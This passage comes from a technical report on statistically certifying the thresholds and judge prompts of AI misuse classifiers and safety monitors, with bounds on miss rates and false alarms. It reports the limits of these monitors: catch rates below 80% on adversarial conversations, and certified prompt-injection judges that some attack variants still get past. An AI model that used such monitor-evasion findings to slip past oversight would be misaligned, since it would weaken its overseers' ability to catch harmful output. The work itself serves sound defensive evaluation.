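A penalty estimated from the data might be smaller than the VC penalty. Maximal discrepancy, which compares two halves of the sample, is simple enough to compute by hand. Take eight requests, with a miss cost of 100 and a false-alarm cost of 1:

- First half: harmful requests scoring 0.60 and 0.90, harmless ones scoring 0.20 and 0.30.
- Second half: harmful requests scoring 0.35 and 0.80, harmless ones scoring 0.10 and 0.50.

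Nine thresholds cover every possible way to label them:

| Threshold | Total cost, first half | Total cost, second half | Average utility, first half minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 101 | 25.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 100 | 25.00 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 200 | 25.00 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

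The largest difference is 25.25, so that is the penalty for the class of all thresholds. The VC penalty for eight requests would be 74. Over the whole sample, the best threshold is 0.30, with one false alarm and an empirical utility of −0.125, or −25.375 after the penalty. The cost-derived cutoff flags every request, with four false alarms and an empirical utility of −0.50. Its utility is the same in both halves, so its penalty is zero and SRM chooses it.

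Swapping the two halves reduces the largest difference to 0.25, at a threshold of 0.10. The penalty is then much smaller, and the threshold of 0.30, with a penalised utility of −0.375, beats the cutoff. So whether SRM tunes the threshold on these eight requests depends on which half comes first.

Simulated maximal discrepancy was designed to reduce this kind of dependence. If we pair the requests in the order listed, so that 0.60 goes with 0.35, 0.90 with 0.80, and so on, there are 16 ways to swap or not swap the members of the four pairs. The penalty is at least 25 in 12 of them and at most 0.25 in the other four. The average is 18.9, so SRM keeps the cutoff. Averaging gives a more stable answer, but the penalty still depends almost entirely on where four harmful requests happened to score.

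### When harm is rare

In the examples so far, half the requests were harmful, which makes the penalties look smaller relative to what is at stake. In a random sample of traffic where 1% of requests are harmful and the costs are still 100 and 1, catching every harmful request instead of none saves 100 cost units on one request in every hundred, or an average of 1 per request. With 200 labelled requests, the penalty for all thresholds is 23 cost units, which is 23 times that saving. On Su's scale, which is four times larger, the saving is 4 units and the penalty is about 92.

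Here SRM keeps the cutoff almost regardless of the labels. A typical sample of 200 requests contains two harmful ones, and even a cutoff that got every request wrong would lose only 1.99 per request, so no grid value could beat it by 14.8. The penalty for all thresholds falls to 1 cost unit only at roughly 250,000 labelled requests, about 2,500 of them harmful. The penalty for the nine grid values falls to that level at about 44,000 labelled requests.

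These sample sizes don't depend on the miss cost. The penalty is the miss cost times √(2 log(n + 1) ÷ n), and catching every harmful request is worth the miss cost times prevalence, so raising the miss cost scales both equally. As harmful requests become rarer, the number of requests needed grows a little faster than the inverse square of prevalence, reaching about 35 million at a prevalence of 0.1%.

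A developer can avoid much of this by collecting harmful and harmless examples separately. If the sample has 100 of each and the developer reweights the errors to match traffic with a prevalence of 1%, a miss in the sample costs 100 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and a false alarm costs 1 × 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The average cost on the sample still estimates the average cost in traffic, but the largest possible cost is now 2. With 200 requests, the penalty falls from 14.8 to 0.30 for the grid and from 23.0 to 0.46 for all thresholds. SRM could now select the grid, since a good grid value could plausibly lower the average cost by more than 0.30 per request.

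This only works if the developer knows the prevalence of harmful requests in traffic and can collect typical examples of them. Both are difficult. If the true prevalence is twice what the developer assumed, each miss gets about half the weight it should. Attacks written by testers may also score quite differently from those that real users send.

### Harms without a limit

The miss cost cancels only if every miss costs the same. Suppose one harmful request in a thousand would cost 1,000,000 to miss, perhaps because it concerns a pathogen, and the rest still cost 100. The average cost of a miss rises from 100 to about 1,100, but the largest cost, which determines the penalty, rises 10,000-fold. The penalty therefore becomes about 900 times larger relative to the value of catching every harmful request. Since the penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample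 size, offsetting this increase would take more than 800,000 times as many examples.

If the possible harm has no upper limit, there is no *M* and the VC penalty is undefined. A better formula would not solve the problem, because the average cost might depend mostly on events so rare that a sample of any practical size contains none of them. The developer can cap the harm, but the guarantee then applies only to the capped utility, which counts a disaster ten times worse than the cap as no worse than the cap. It may be more sensible to leave the worst categories out of the tuning and set low thresholds for them by judgement.

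### Counting harmful and harmless requests separately

Rates are easier to bound than costs, because a miss rate can't exceed 100% however bad the harm. A threshold's miss rate is the share of harmful requests that score at or below it, so plotting the miss rate against the threshold gives the cumulative distribution of harmful requests' scores. Statisticians have known for decades how accurately a sample estimates such a curve.

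The result is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. In the form given by *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), the curve from a sample of *m* examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, nowhere further from the true curve than

√(log(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

The inequality covers every threshold at once, including one that a developer picks after looking at the data. At 95% confidence it gives these margins:

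| Harmful examples | Margin on the miss rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

With 50 harmful examples, a tuned threshold that misses 5% of them could miss as many as 24% of harmful requests in general. Reducing that margin from 19 percentage points to one takes about 18,400 harmful examples. Reeve (2024) recounts in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* that Massart improved on the original 1956 proof in 1990 by finding the best possible constant. So unlike the VC penalty, these margins owe little to loose constants.

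The same inequality gives a margin for the false-alarm rate, and the two margins together give one for cost. At a prevalence of 1% and costs of 100 for a missed harm and 1 for a false alarm, the average cost per request is the miss rate plus 0.99 times the false-alarm rate. Suppose a team labels 10,000 random requests and finds 100 harmful ones. If it splits the 5% risk of failure equally between the two rates' margins, the estimated miss rate is accurate to within 14.8 percentage points and the estimated false-alarm rate to within 1.5. The estimated average cost is then accurate to within 0.16 at every threshold. The VC penalty for the same sample is 4.3, about 26 times as large. Flagging nothing would cost 1 per request, so a margin of 0.16 is tight enough to be informative.

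Much of the improvement comes from applying the miss cost only to harmful requests, in proportion to how common they are. The inequality also uses the ordering of thresholds, which removes the logarithm of the sample size.

Chen and colleagues use the inequality to set a detector's threshold from safe examples alone. If the developer aims for a false-alarm rate of 5% and has 1,000 safe examples, the true rate is at most 9.3% with 95% confidence. They point out that this bound doesn't limit the share of harmful inputs the detector misses, which depends on how those inputs score.

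The margin from the standard inequality is the same at every threshold, so subtracting it, like subtracting Su's penalty, can't change which threshold scores best. But chance errors are usually smaller when the true miss rate is close to zero, and newer versions of the inequality use this. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the miss rate. Their theorem doesn't specify the constants, so a developer can't calculate a margin from it. It also applies only to miss rates above a small minimum, which they show to be unavoidable.

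Reeve proves a version of the bound with explicit constants. Among thresholds with a true miss rate of 10% or less, a sample of 1,000 harmful examples understates the miss rate of any of them by at most 2.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The one-sided form of the standard inequality allows 3.9 points. With 50 harmful examples, the limits are 8.5 and 17.3 points, so even under Reeve's bound, a threshold that misses 10% of harmful requests could appear to miss only 1.5%.

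### Less pessimistic bounds

A defender of complexity penalties could reply that the VC penalty is an old and crude bound, and that better ones exist. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, suggest penalising each rule according to how much its losses vary across the sample. Their method picks the rule with the lowest value of

average loss + λ√(sample variance ÷ n)

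where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty differs from one threshold to the next, so it can change which one wins. It should also help to prevent misses, since a single miss at a cost of 100 raises the variance far more than a few false alarms do.

The variance penalty doesn't help in the ten-request example. On the sample, the threshold of 0.40 produces two false alarms, and its losses have a variance of 0.18. The threshold of 0.52 produces one, with a variance of 0.10. The penalty therefore favours 0.52, the wrong choice, even more strongly than empirical utility does. The sample contains none of the harmful requests that 0.52 misses, so they can't add to the variance of its losses. The local versions of the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality don't help either, because both thresholds have a miss rate of zero on the sample.

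Variance-based bounds reduce the amount of data needed. For the nine grid values at a prevalence of 1%, Maurer and Pontil's bound falls to 1 cost unit at about 3,400 random requests, even for a threshold that misses every harmful request. The VC penalty needs 44,000 requests to fall that far. But Maurer and Pontil's bound includes a term that depends on the largest possible cost rather than the variance. With 200 requests and 95% confidence, that term alone is 6.9 cost units for the grid. In the more general version of the bound needed to cover all thresholds, the term is 85 cost units, well above the VC penalty of 23.

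The method also requires bounded losses, and its main theoretical advantage depends on the best rule's losses not varying at all. In that case, the method's shortfall from the best rule shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Maurer and Pontil give such a case in which the shortfall from choosing the rule with the lowest average loss shrinks no faster than 1/√n. For a misuse classifier, zero variance would in practice require a threshold that perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which is impossible if the two groups' scores overlap.

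Other bounds use the margin, which here means how far examples lie from the boundary between flagging and not flagging. Bartlett and colleagues describe one for linear classifiers. It takes the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by less than a chosen distance, and adds a term that grows as that distance shrinks. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, which is useful for an activation probe with thousands of them but matters little for a threshold on a single score, where there is only one.

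The constants are also very large. With 200 examples, the added term is at least 20, on a scale where getting every request wrong counts as 1. Even in the most favourable case, the term doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 170,000 examples. Bartlett and colleagues warn that these estimates may be much worse than their other ones.

This bound is also a poor match for unequal costs, because it counts every error equally. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a good threshold flags many requests that are probably harmless, but the bound gives each resulting false alarm the same weight as a miss.

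## Theory: guarantees on one error rate at a time

Su's method requires a number for how bad each miss is, and few developers could defend any particular choice. They may find it easier to decide that a classifier should miss at most 5% of harmful requests and, within that limit, raise as few false alarms as possible. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose hypothesis tests limit the chance of one error and minimise the chance of the other.

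### A cap instead of a price

Neyman and Pearson's theory assumes that the tester knows the distribution of the data under each hypothesis. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, use labelled examples instead. They cap the false-alarm rate and minimise the miss rate, but the same approach can cap the miss rate and minimise the false-alarm rate, which usually suits a misuse classifier better.

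Scott and Nowak argue that a limit on an error rate is sometimes easier to set than a cost. It is hard to say how much worse overlooking a malignant tumour is than flagging a benign one, but a security team knows how many network alerts it can inspect. The limit also doesn't depend on prevalence, so a developer can collect 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples without reweighting them to match traffic. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, add that a cost-benefit analysis may be morally unacceptable in fields such as medical diagnosis.

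A cap on the miss rate still implies a judgment about how many false alarms a catch is worth. In the ten-request example, where harmful scores run from 0.40 to 1 and harmless ones from 0 to 0.80, a threshold of 0.43 misses 5% of harmful requests. Lowering it to 0.40 would catch those too, but would raise the false-alarm rate by 3.75 percentage points. In traffic with one harmful request in a thousand, that is about 750 more false alarms for each extra catch. A developer who stops at 5% has in effect decided that a catch isn't worth 750 false alarms. But tightening the cap from 10% to 5% also added about 750 false alarms per extra catch, and the developer accepted that. If 750 is too many, the cap should have been looser, and if it isn't, there was no reason to stop at 5%.

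### Structural risk minimisation with a cap

Scott and Nowak's version of SRM also starts from nested classes of rules. With the cap on misses, it works like this:

1. In each class, keep only the rules whose miss rate on the sample is no higher than the cap plus a tolerance.
2. Among those, find the rule with the lowest false-alarm rate on the sample.
3. Add a penalty for the complexity of the class to that false-alarm rate, and choose the class with the lowest total.

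With high probability, the chosen rule's false-alarm rate is then close to the best trade-off in the hierarchy, and its miss rate exceeds the cap by at most an amount that shrinks as the number of harmful examples grows.

Su's penalty cancels out when all the candidates are thresholds on one score, but Scott and Nowak's tolerance still affects the choice because it determines which thresholds qualify. It admits thresholds whose miss rate on the sample exceeds the cap. For example, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margin for 100 harmful examples is 14 percentage points. If that is the tolerance and the cap is 5%, a threshold that misses 18% of those examples qualifies, and its true miss rate could be as high as 32%. A tolerance based on the VC dimension would be larger, and Scott and Nowak acknowledge that the inequality behind it is too loose for most practical settings.

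The tolerance is there because an unlucky sample could otherwise rule out the best classifier whose true error rate meets the cap. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) describes some such slack as typical when the distribution of the capped class is unknown. Rigollet and Tong's *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) instead made the requirement on the sample stricter than the cap, so that the true error rate would stay below the cap with high probability. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes this as a significant departure.

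The stricter requirement is the right one for a developer who worries about misses, but meeting it with a general-purpose margin takes many harmful examples. The one-sided Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margin falls to 5 percentage points only at about 600 harmful examples, and to 1 point at about 15,000. With fewer, no threshold qualifies for the corresponding cap of 5% or 1%, even if it misses nothing in the sample. Adding harmless examples doesn't shrink the margin. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) gives penalties that can differ from rule to rule, but its penalty on each error rate also shrinks only with the number of examples in that rate's own class.

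### The order-statistic algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found a way to need far fewer examples. Their algorithm works with any classifier that produces a score. They wrote it for a severe class that should score low, but Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HNPclassifier*, state the same rule for a severe class that should score high, as harmful requests do:

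1. Set aside some of the harmful examples at random. (Tong and his co-authors set aside half.) Train the classifier on the rest, together with the harmless examples.
2. Score the *n* harmful examples that were set aside, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k*, consider a threshold just below the *k*-th lowest score, which misses *k* − 1 of these examples. Calculate the probability that its true miss rate is above the cap.
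4. Choose the highest rank for which that probability is at most 5%, or whatever risk of failure the developer accepts. This threshold has the fewest false alarms of those that qualify.

The third step needs no knowledge of how the scores are distributed. For a 5% cap, think of the score below which exactly 5% of all harmful requests fall. A threshold breaks the cap only if it is above that score. A threshold just below the *k*-th lowest example can be above it only if fewer than *k* of the *n* examples fell below it, and each example had a 5% chance of doing so. The probability of breaking a cap α is therefore at most the binomial probability of fewer than *k* successes in *n* trials:

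Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1) of C(*n*, *j*) × α^*j* × (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples out of *n*. If no two scores tie, this probability is exact, so there is no loose constant to improve.

With 100 harmful examples and a 5% cap on the miss rate, a threshold that misses none of them has a 0.6% chance of exceeding the cap. The chance is 3.7% with one miss and 11.8% with two, so the algorithm allows one miss.

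A developer might instead allow five misses out of 100, so that the miss rate on the sample equals the cap. Under the formula, that threshold has a 62% chance of exceeding the cap. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each and set the threshold so that the sample error rate was no more than 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. The sample rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it, so matching it to the cap leaves no margin for sampling error.

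### The smallest sample that works

The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose is just below the lowest harmful score. It breaks the cap only if all *n* examples happened to score above the critical value, which has probability (1 − α)^*n*. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − α)

For a 5% cap, 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048, so the developer needs 59 examples. For a 1% cap, it takes 299. If the threshold misses some of the held-out examples, the sample has to be larger:

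| Misses among the held-out harmful examples | Examples needed for a 5% cap | Examples needed for a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

If a threshold misses no harmful examples in the sample, guaranteeing a 5% cap on its miss rate takes about a tenth as many examples as the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margin requires, and a 1% cap takes about a fiftieth. That margin needs more examples because it also covers thresholds with miss rates near 50%, where chance errors are larger.

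All of these examples must be harmful, and harmful requests are scarce. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a team must label about 59,000 random requests to find 59 harmful ones, and about 299,000 to find 299. If it labels 10,000 and finds ten, the lowest cap on the miss rate it can guarantee with 95% confidence is 26%. With the five harmful examples in the ten-request sample, the lowest cap is 45%. The tuned threshold of 0.52 actually misses 20%, so the guarantee is correct but gives little reassurance. For the threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that catches all 100 harmful records, the same calculation gives a cap of 3.0%, if the records are independent and typical of later attacks.

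Other fields have the same difficulty. Tong and his co-authors applied their algorithm to records from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass killings around the world. Only 60 of its 6,365 usable observations preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. Holding out half of those 60 leaves 30, too few to support a 5% cap on the miss rate at 95% confidence. With a random forest, their best classifier, they suggested a cap of 20% at 90% confidence if political scientists wanted to keep the false alarm rate at or below 40%.

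A developer with too few examples can make up for part of the shortage with assumptions. The 2018 paper by Tong, Xia and colleagues describes a lung cancer data set with only 31 cases of the rarer cancer. Their alternative assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. It estimates the threshold from the fitted distributions, which removes the minimum sample size. This seems risky for a misuse classifier, because the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring few per cent of harmful requests. Those are probably unusual attacks that a distribution fitted to ordinary ones would describe badly.

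Unlike Su's guarantee, a cap doesn't need an upper limit on the harm from a miss. But every miss counts equally towards it, so a classifier could keep its miss rate across all harmful requests under a 5% cap while missing every request about pathogens. Yang and colleagues' software lets the user rank classes by severity and set a cap for each. Every capped class needs its own minimum sample. If one request in a thousand is harmful and one harmful request in a thousand concerns a pathogen, finding 59 pathogen requests would require labelling about 59 million random requests. In practice, someone would have to write the examples, and the guarantee would cover only requests like those.

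### Guarantees that hold on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Their method applies to any loss that has an upper bound and never increases as a setting becomes more cautious. A miss counts as a loss of 1 and a catch as 0, and lowering the threshold can only turn misses into catches. If a threshold misses *k* of *n* held-out harmful examples, the method accepts it when

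(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ cap

and then chooses the highest threshold that passes. The added 1 treats the next harmful request as if it were certain to be a miss. The proof rests on symmetry. If the *n* examples and the next request come from the same source, any of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the last to arrive, so its chance of being a miss is no more than the share of misses among all of them.

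Even a threshold that misses none of the *n* harmful examples passes only if 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) is no greater than the cap. A 5% cap therefore requires at least 19 harmful examples and a 1% cap at least 99, about a third as many as the order-statistic algorithm needs.

The saving comes from guaranteeing only an average miss rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the next case and the calibration data, the held-out examples used to set the threshold. If many developers each set a threshold from their own sample with a 5% cap, their miss rates would average at most 5%, but any one developer's could be much higher. With 100 harmful examples and a 5% cap, conformal risk control allows four misses. The true miss rate then averages 4.95% and exceeds 5% in 44% of samples. With 99 examples and a 1% cap, conformal risk control allows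 no misses, and the true miss rate exceeds 1% in 37% of samples and 3% in about one in twenty.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show how much the error rate can vary with the calibration sample. In one, they set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses, using 1,000 images to set the threshold. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have gone over 10%. The average may be what matters to a company that recalibrates often, but a developer who sets one threshold and leaves it for a year has more reason to care about the miss rate that results from its particular sample.

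The method can't cap total cost, because lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the cap. They suggest replacing each request's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This achieves little for a misuse classifier, because the most cautious threshold flags every harmless request, so each one would count as a false alarm at every threshold.

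*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the essential condition for the proof is stability, meaning roughly that removing one example barely changes the result. A threshold tuned on few examples with unequal costs can be very unstable. In the ten-request example, removing the harmless request that scored 0.52 lowers the most cautious of the best thresholds from 0.52 to 0.37, and the expected cost per request falls from 10.2 to 0.27.

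### Testing many candidates

In 2021, Angelopoulos, Bates and three others published Learn-then-Test, a method that requires neither a one-way relationship nor an ordering of the candidates. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) summarise how it works in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. The developer fixes a list of candidates in advance and tests the hypothesis that each one breaks the cap. A correction for the number of tests ensures, with the chosen confidence, that every candidate that passes meets the cap. The developer can then pick any of these, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

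The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of failure by the number of candidates. Showing with 95% confidence that a candidate with no observed misses has a miss rate of at most 5% takes 59 harmful examples if it is the only candidate, 117 if there are 20 candidates and 194 if there are 1,000. The required number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, much as the square of Su's penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of ways a class can label the sample.

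Thresholds on one score can be tested in order, which avoids the correction. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the most cautious threshold, tests each at the full level and stops at the first failure. These thresholds decide whether a language model answers or abstains on tasks such as extracting names from text. The choice of statistical bound made a large difference. Of 716 combinations of model, data set and score, the standard Hoeffding bound certified 51 at strict targets, Maurer and Pontil's variance-based bound certified 72, and a bound based on sequential betting certified 80. A single yes-or-no error such as a miss is simpler to bound, because the binomial calculation is exact.

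### Monitoring a language model as it writes

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used these methods to stop harmful output while a language model was still producing it. A second model scores the safety of the output so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold with either conformal risk control or a high-probability bound. An error counts once per conversation, so the cap applies to the whole conversation rather than to each step.

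The main experiments capped false alarms and tested the monitor on two sets of harmful interactions and a set of mathematics problems, where it had to spot wrong solutions. Both methods kept false alarms within the cap, but the catch rate depended on the quality of the score. On one harmful set, where the scoring model had learned from similar data, the monitor caught nearly everything. The other set contained conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. There the monitor relied on the general-purpose guard model Llama Guard, and its catch rate levelled off below 80%. On the mathematics problems, with false alarms capped at about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions using a dedicated scoring model, but only about half using the answering model's own word probabilities.

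Schirmer and colleagues also capped missed detections, and knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed such a cap. The cap held, which shows that the calculation works for misses, but strict caps caused many false alarms. They ran this test only on mathematics, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a strict cap would cause in misuse detection.

### Choosing a prompt instead of a threshold

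Some guardrails have no score to put a threshold on. Jawad and colleagues point out that Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't return word probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A developer who uses such a model as a judge that answers only "block" or "allow" can adjust little except its instructions.

They therefore search for a prompt with a certified miss rate. Their simpler procedure, CPS, uses training data to write 20 candidate prompts. It then tests each on separate labelled examples, with the Bonferroni correction, and chooses the certified prompt that flags the fewest harmless inputs. Their other procedure, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to the test results.

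Searching over prompts is a much larger selection problem than searching over thresholds. At most *n* + 1 thresholds give different results on a sample of *n* requests, and each flags everything that a higher one does. Prompts have no such order, and a developer can always write another. If the developer revises a prompt after seeing which test examples it missed, the candidates include everything the revision could have produced, so correcting only for the prompts actually tried is not enough. CRISP limits this problem by revealing very little about the certification examples. It tests each prompt on the training data first, and if the result on the certification data is close enough, it reports only the training result. Otherwise, it releases a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

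Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on two sets of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input), with two judge models and caps of 10%, 20% and 30% at 90% confidence. Every certified prompt stayed within its cap on new test data. CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, but CPS found none in four of them. The correction helps explain CPS's failures. The smaller set, Deepset, had 149 harmful examples for certification. By the binomial formula, a CPS prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still be certified at the 10% cap, whereas a single prompt fixed in advance could have missed nine.

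CRISP's prompts also blocked many harmless inputs when the cap on the miss rate was strict. On the larger data set, BIPIA, with the weaker of the two judges, the certified prompt let through 58% of harmless inputs under a 10% cap and 86% under a 30% cap. Jawad and colleagues then redrew this data set 50 times. CRISP certified a prompt on 49 of the draws under a 20% cap and on all 50 under a 30% cap, and none of these prompts exceeded its cap on the test data. Miss rates averaged 9% under the 20% cap and 15% under the 30% cap, about half of what was allowed. The certificates were therefore stricter than necessary, which probably caused extra false alarms.

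The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who tries many versions of the same attack. In a separate test with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each, the prompt certified at 10% let at least one variant through for at most 7% of the attacks, or two of the 30. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers reached 80%. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

### Wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), Yao, Rava and colleagues studied what happens when some labels are wrong. In their model, the examples labelled harmful and those labelled harmless each include both truly harmful and truly harmless ones. Apart from their labels, the mislabelled examples are typical of their true class.

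Under these assumptions, the order-statistic algorithm still keeps misses below the cap, but further below than necessary. Harmless requests with a "harmful" label tend to score low, so the algorithm lowers the threshold to catch them. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, 15% of the labels in each class were wrong and the cap was 5%. A threshold that exactly met the cap when measured with these labels would have a true error rate of 0.6% for the protected class. The other error rate, which corresponds to false alarms here, would be 70%, compared with 36% if the labels were correct.

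Their correction estimates how far the wrong labels inflate the apparent miss rate. Let *a* be the share of examples labelled harmful that really are harmful, and *b* the share of examples labelled harmless that are in fact harmful. The inflation at a given threshold is

(1 − *a*) ÷ (*a* − *b*) × (share of "harmless" examples not flagged − share of "harmful" examples not flagged)

The developer can estimate the second bracket from the labels it already has. The algorithm subtracts this estimate from its upper limit on the miss rate, which permits a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. The estimate requires examples beyond those used to train the classifier and set the threshold.

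The developer also has to supply *a* and *b*, and should err towards assuming too few wrong labels. An overestimate makes the correction too large and can push misses above the cap. Even unbiased estimates are inadequate, because they will sometimes be too high. Yao and colleagues rely on experts to provide safe lower limits on the amount of label error.

The assumption that wrongly labelled examples are typical of their class is doubtful for misuse. Labellers are more likely to overlook a disguised attack than an obvious one, and a classifier may well miss it too. If labellers mark 10% of harmful requests as harmless, and the classifier gives all of those requests low scores, a threshold that misses 5% of the harmful requests the labellers recognised would miss 14.5% of all harmful requests. The correction can't help because it can only raise the threshold, which is already too high.

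### Choosing between the guarantees

The table compares the methods for a developer who wants to limit misses. The sample sizes are for a 1% cap and no misses among the held-out examples.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the developer must supply | Harmful examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su's SRM | Expected utility close to the best trade-off in the hierarchy | Costs with an upper limit, and prevalence if the sample doesn't match traffic | No minimum, but the penalty is very large in small samples |
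| Scott and Nowak's SRM | Miss rate below the cap plus some slack, with high probability, and a false-alarm rate close to the best trade-off | A cap and nested classes | No minimum, but the slack is large in small samples |
| Order statistics | Miss rate below the cap, with 95% confidence | A cap | 299 |
| Conformal risk control | Miss rate below the cap, averaged over samples | A cap | 99 |
| Learn-then-Test, 20 candidates | Miss rate below the cap for every certified candidate, with 95% confidence | A cap and a fixed list | 597 |

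For a single threshold, the order-statistic algorithm seems the best of these if misses are the main worry and the developer has enough harmful examples. It gives a clear guarantee for the threshold in use, and it returns no threshold if there are too few examples.

The last three methods don't guarantee anything about false alarms. If a score carried no information about harm, a 5% cap on misses would force the classifier to flag about 95% of all requests, and the guarantee would still hold. Every method in the table also requires that later requests come from the same source as the examples. In Kotte's experiments, thresholds calibrated on one data set failed to meet their targets in 14 of 16 transfers to another.

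A cap on misses also doesn't determine which score the developer should use, or whether each category of harm should have its own threshold. Those are choices between simpler and richer classes of rules, where a complexity penalty can still be useful. The order-statistic guarantee holds for any score that the developer fixes without using the held-out harmful examples, so a developer could use SRM to choose the score on one part of the data and cap its misses on the rest. With 118 harmful examples, an even split leaves 59 to choose the score and 59 to set the threshold, which is just enough for a 5% cap if the threshold misses none of the second 59.

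## Simulations: penalised selection against other methods

SRM could still help a developer choose between scores, or between one threshold and several. But a guarantee only limits how badly the penalised choice can turn out, so we need experiments to find out whether it beats simpler methods. Su tested this on artificial data, where the best attainable utility is known.

### Two sources of data and four sets of costs

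Su took the two sources from Elliott and Lieli. In the first, each case has one feature, and the probability of a positive outcome follows a cubic logistic curve that crosses the cutoff three times. A cubic logistic regression therefore has the right shape. Sun (2025), in *Support Vector Decision Making*, notes that a standard test would reject a linear one, which has the wrong shape, only about 35% of the time.

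In the second source, each case has two features, and no logistic curve built from a polynomial matches the true probabilities. A cubic rule can still cross the cutoff wherever the true probability does, so maximum utility estimation can in principle find the best decisions where logistic regression can't.

Each source has two sets of costs. In the first source, one set makes the two errors cost the same, and the other makes them cost nearly the same, with a cutoff that varies between 0.44 and 0.56 depending on the feature. In the second source, the cutoff is 0.75 in both sets, so a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss. One set gives every case equal stakes, and the other triples the stakes for cases near the centre.

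For each combination, Su drew 500 samples of 500 cases and 500 samples of 1,000. The selection methods chose among linear, quadratic and cubic rules, and each chosen rule then classified 5,000 new cases. The table gives the average utility for samples of 500, as a percentage of what someone who knew the true probabilities would get.

| Method | Source 1, equal costs | Source 1, nearly equal costs | Source 2, even stakes | Source 2, higher stakes in the centre |
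|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic rule, no penalty | 67.2 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 51.9 |
| VC penalty | 56.1 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 49.3 |
| Maximal discrepancy | 65.4 | 55.0 | 68.6 | 50.4 |
| Simulated maximal discrepancy | 66.7 | 58.9 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| Rademacher penalty | 66.9 | 58.6 | 69.5 | 53.3 |
| Bootstrap penalty | 65.7 | 57.7 | 69.1 | 52.9 |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 61.3 | 50.4 | 67.3 | 48.3 |
| Logistic regression with AIC | 93.9 | 94.7 | 60.1 | 33.2 |

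In these simulations, the choice between logistic regression and maximum utility estimation matters far more than the choice of penalty. When the logistic curve has the right shape, logistic regression with the Akaike criterion (AIC) gets 93.9%, against 66.9% for the best penalised rule. When the shape is wrong, it gets 60.1%, against 69.5% for the best penalised rule. Increasing the sample to 1,000 cases doesn't help logistic regression, which gets 59.7%, while simulated maximal discrepancy improves to 71.9%.

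A developer who fits a logistic curve to a guard model's scores could be in either position, and may not be able to tell which from a small labelled sample.

### What the penalty adds

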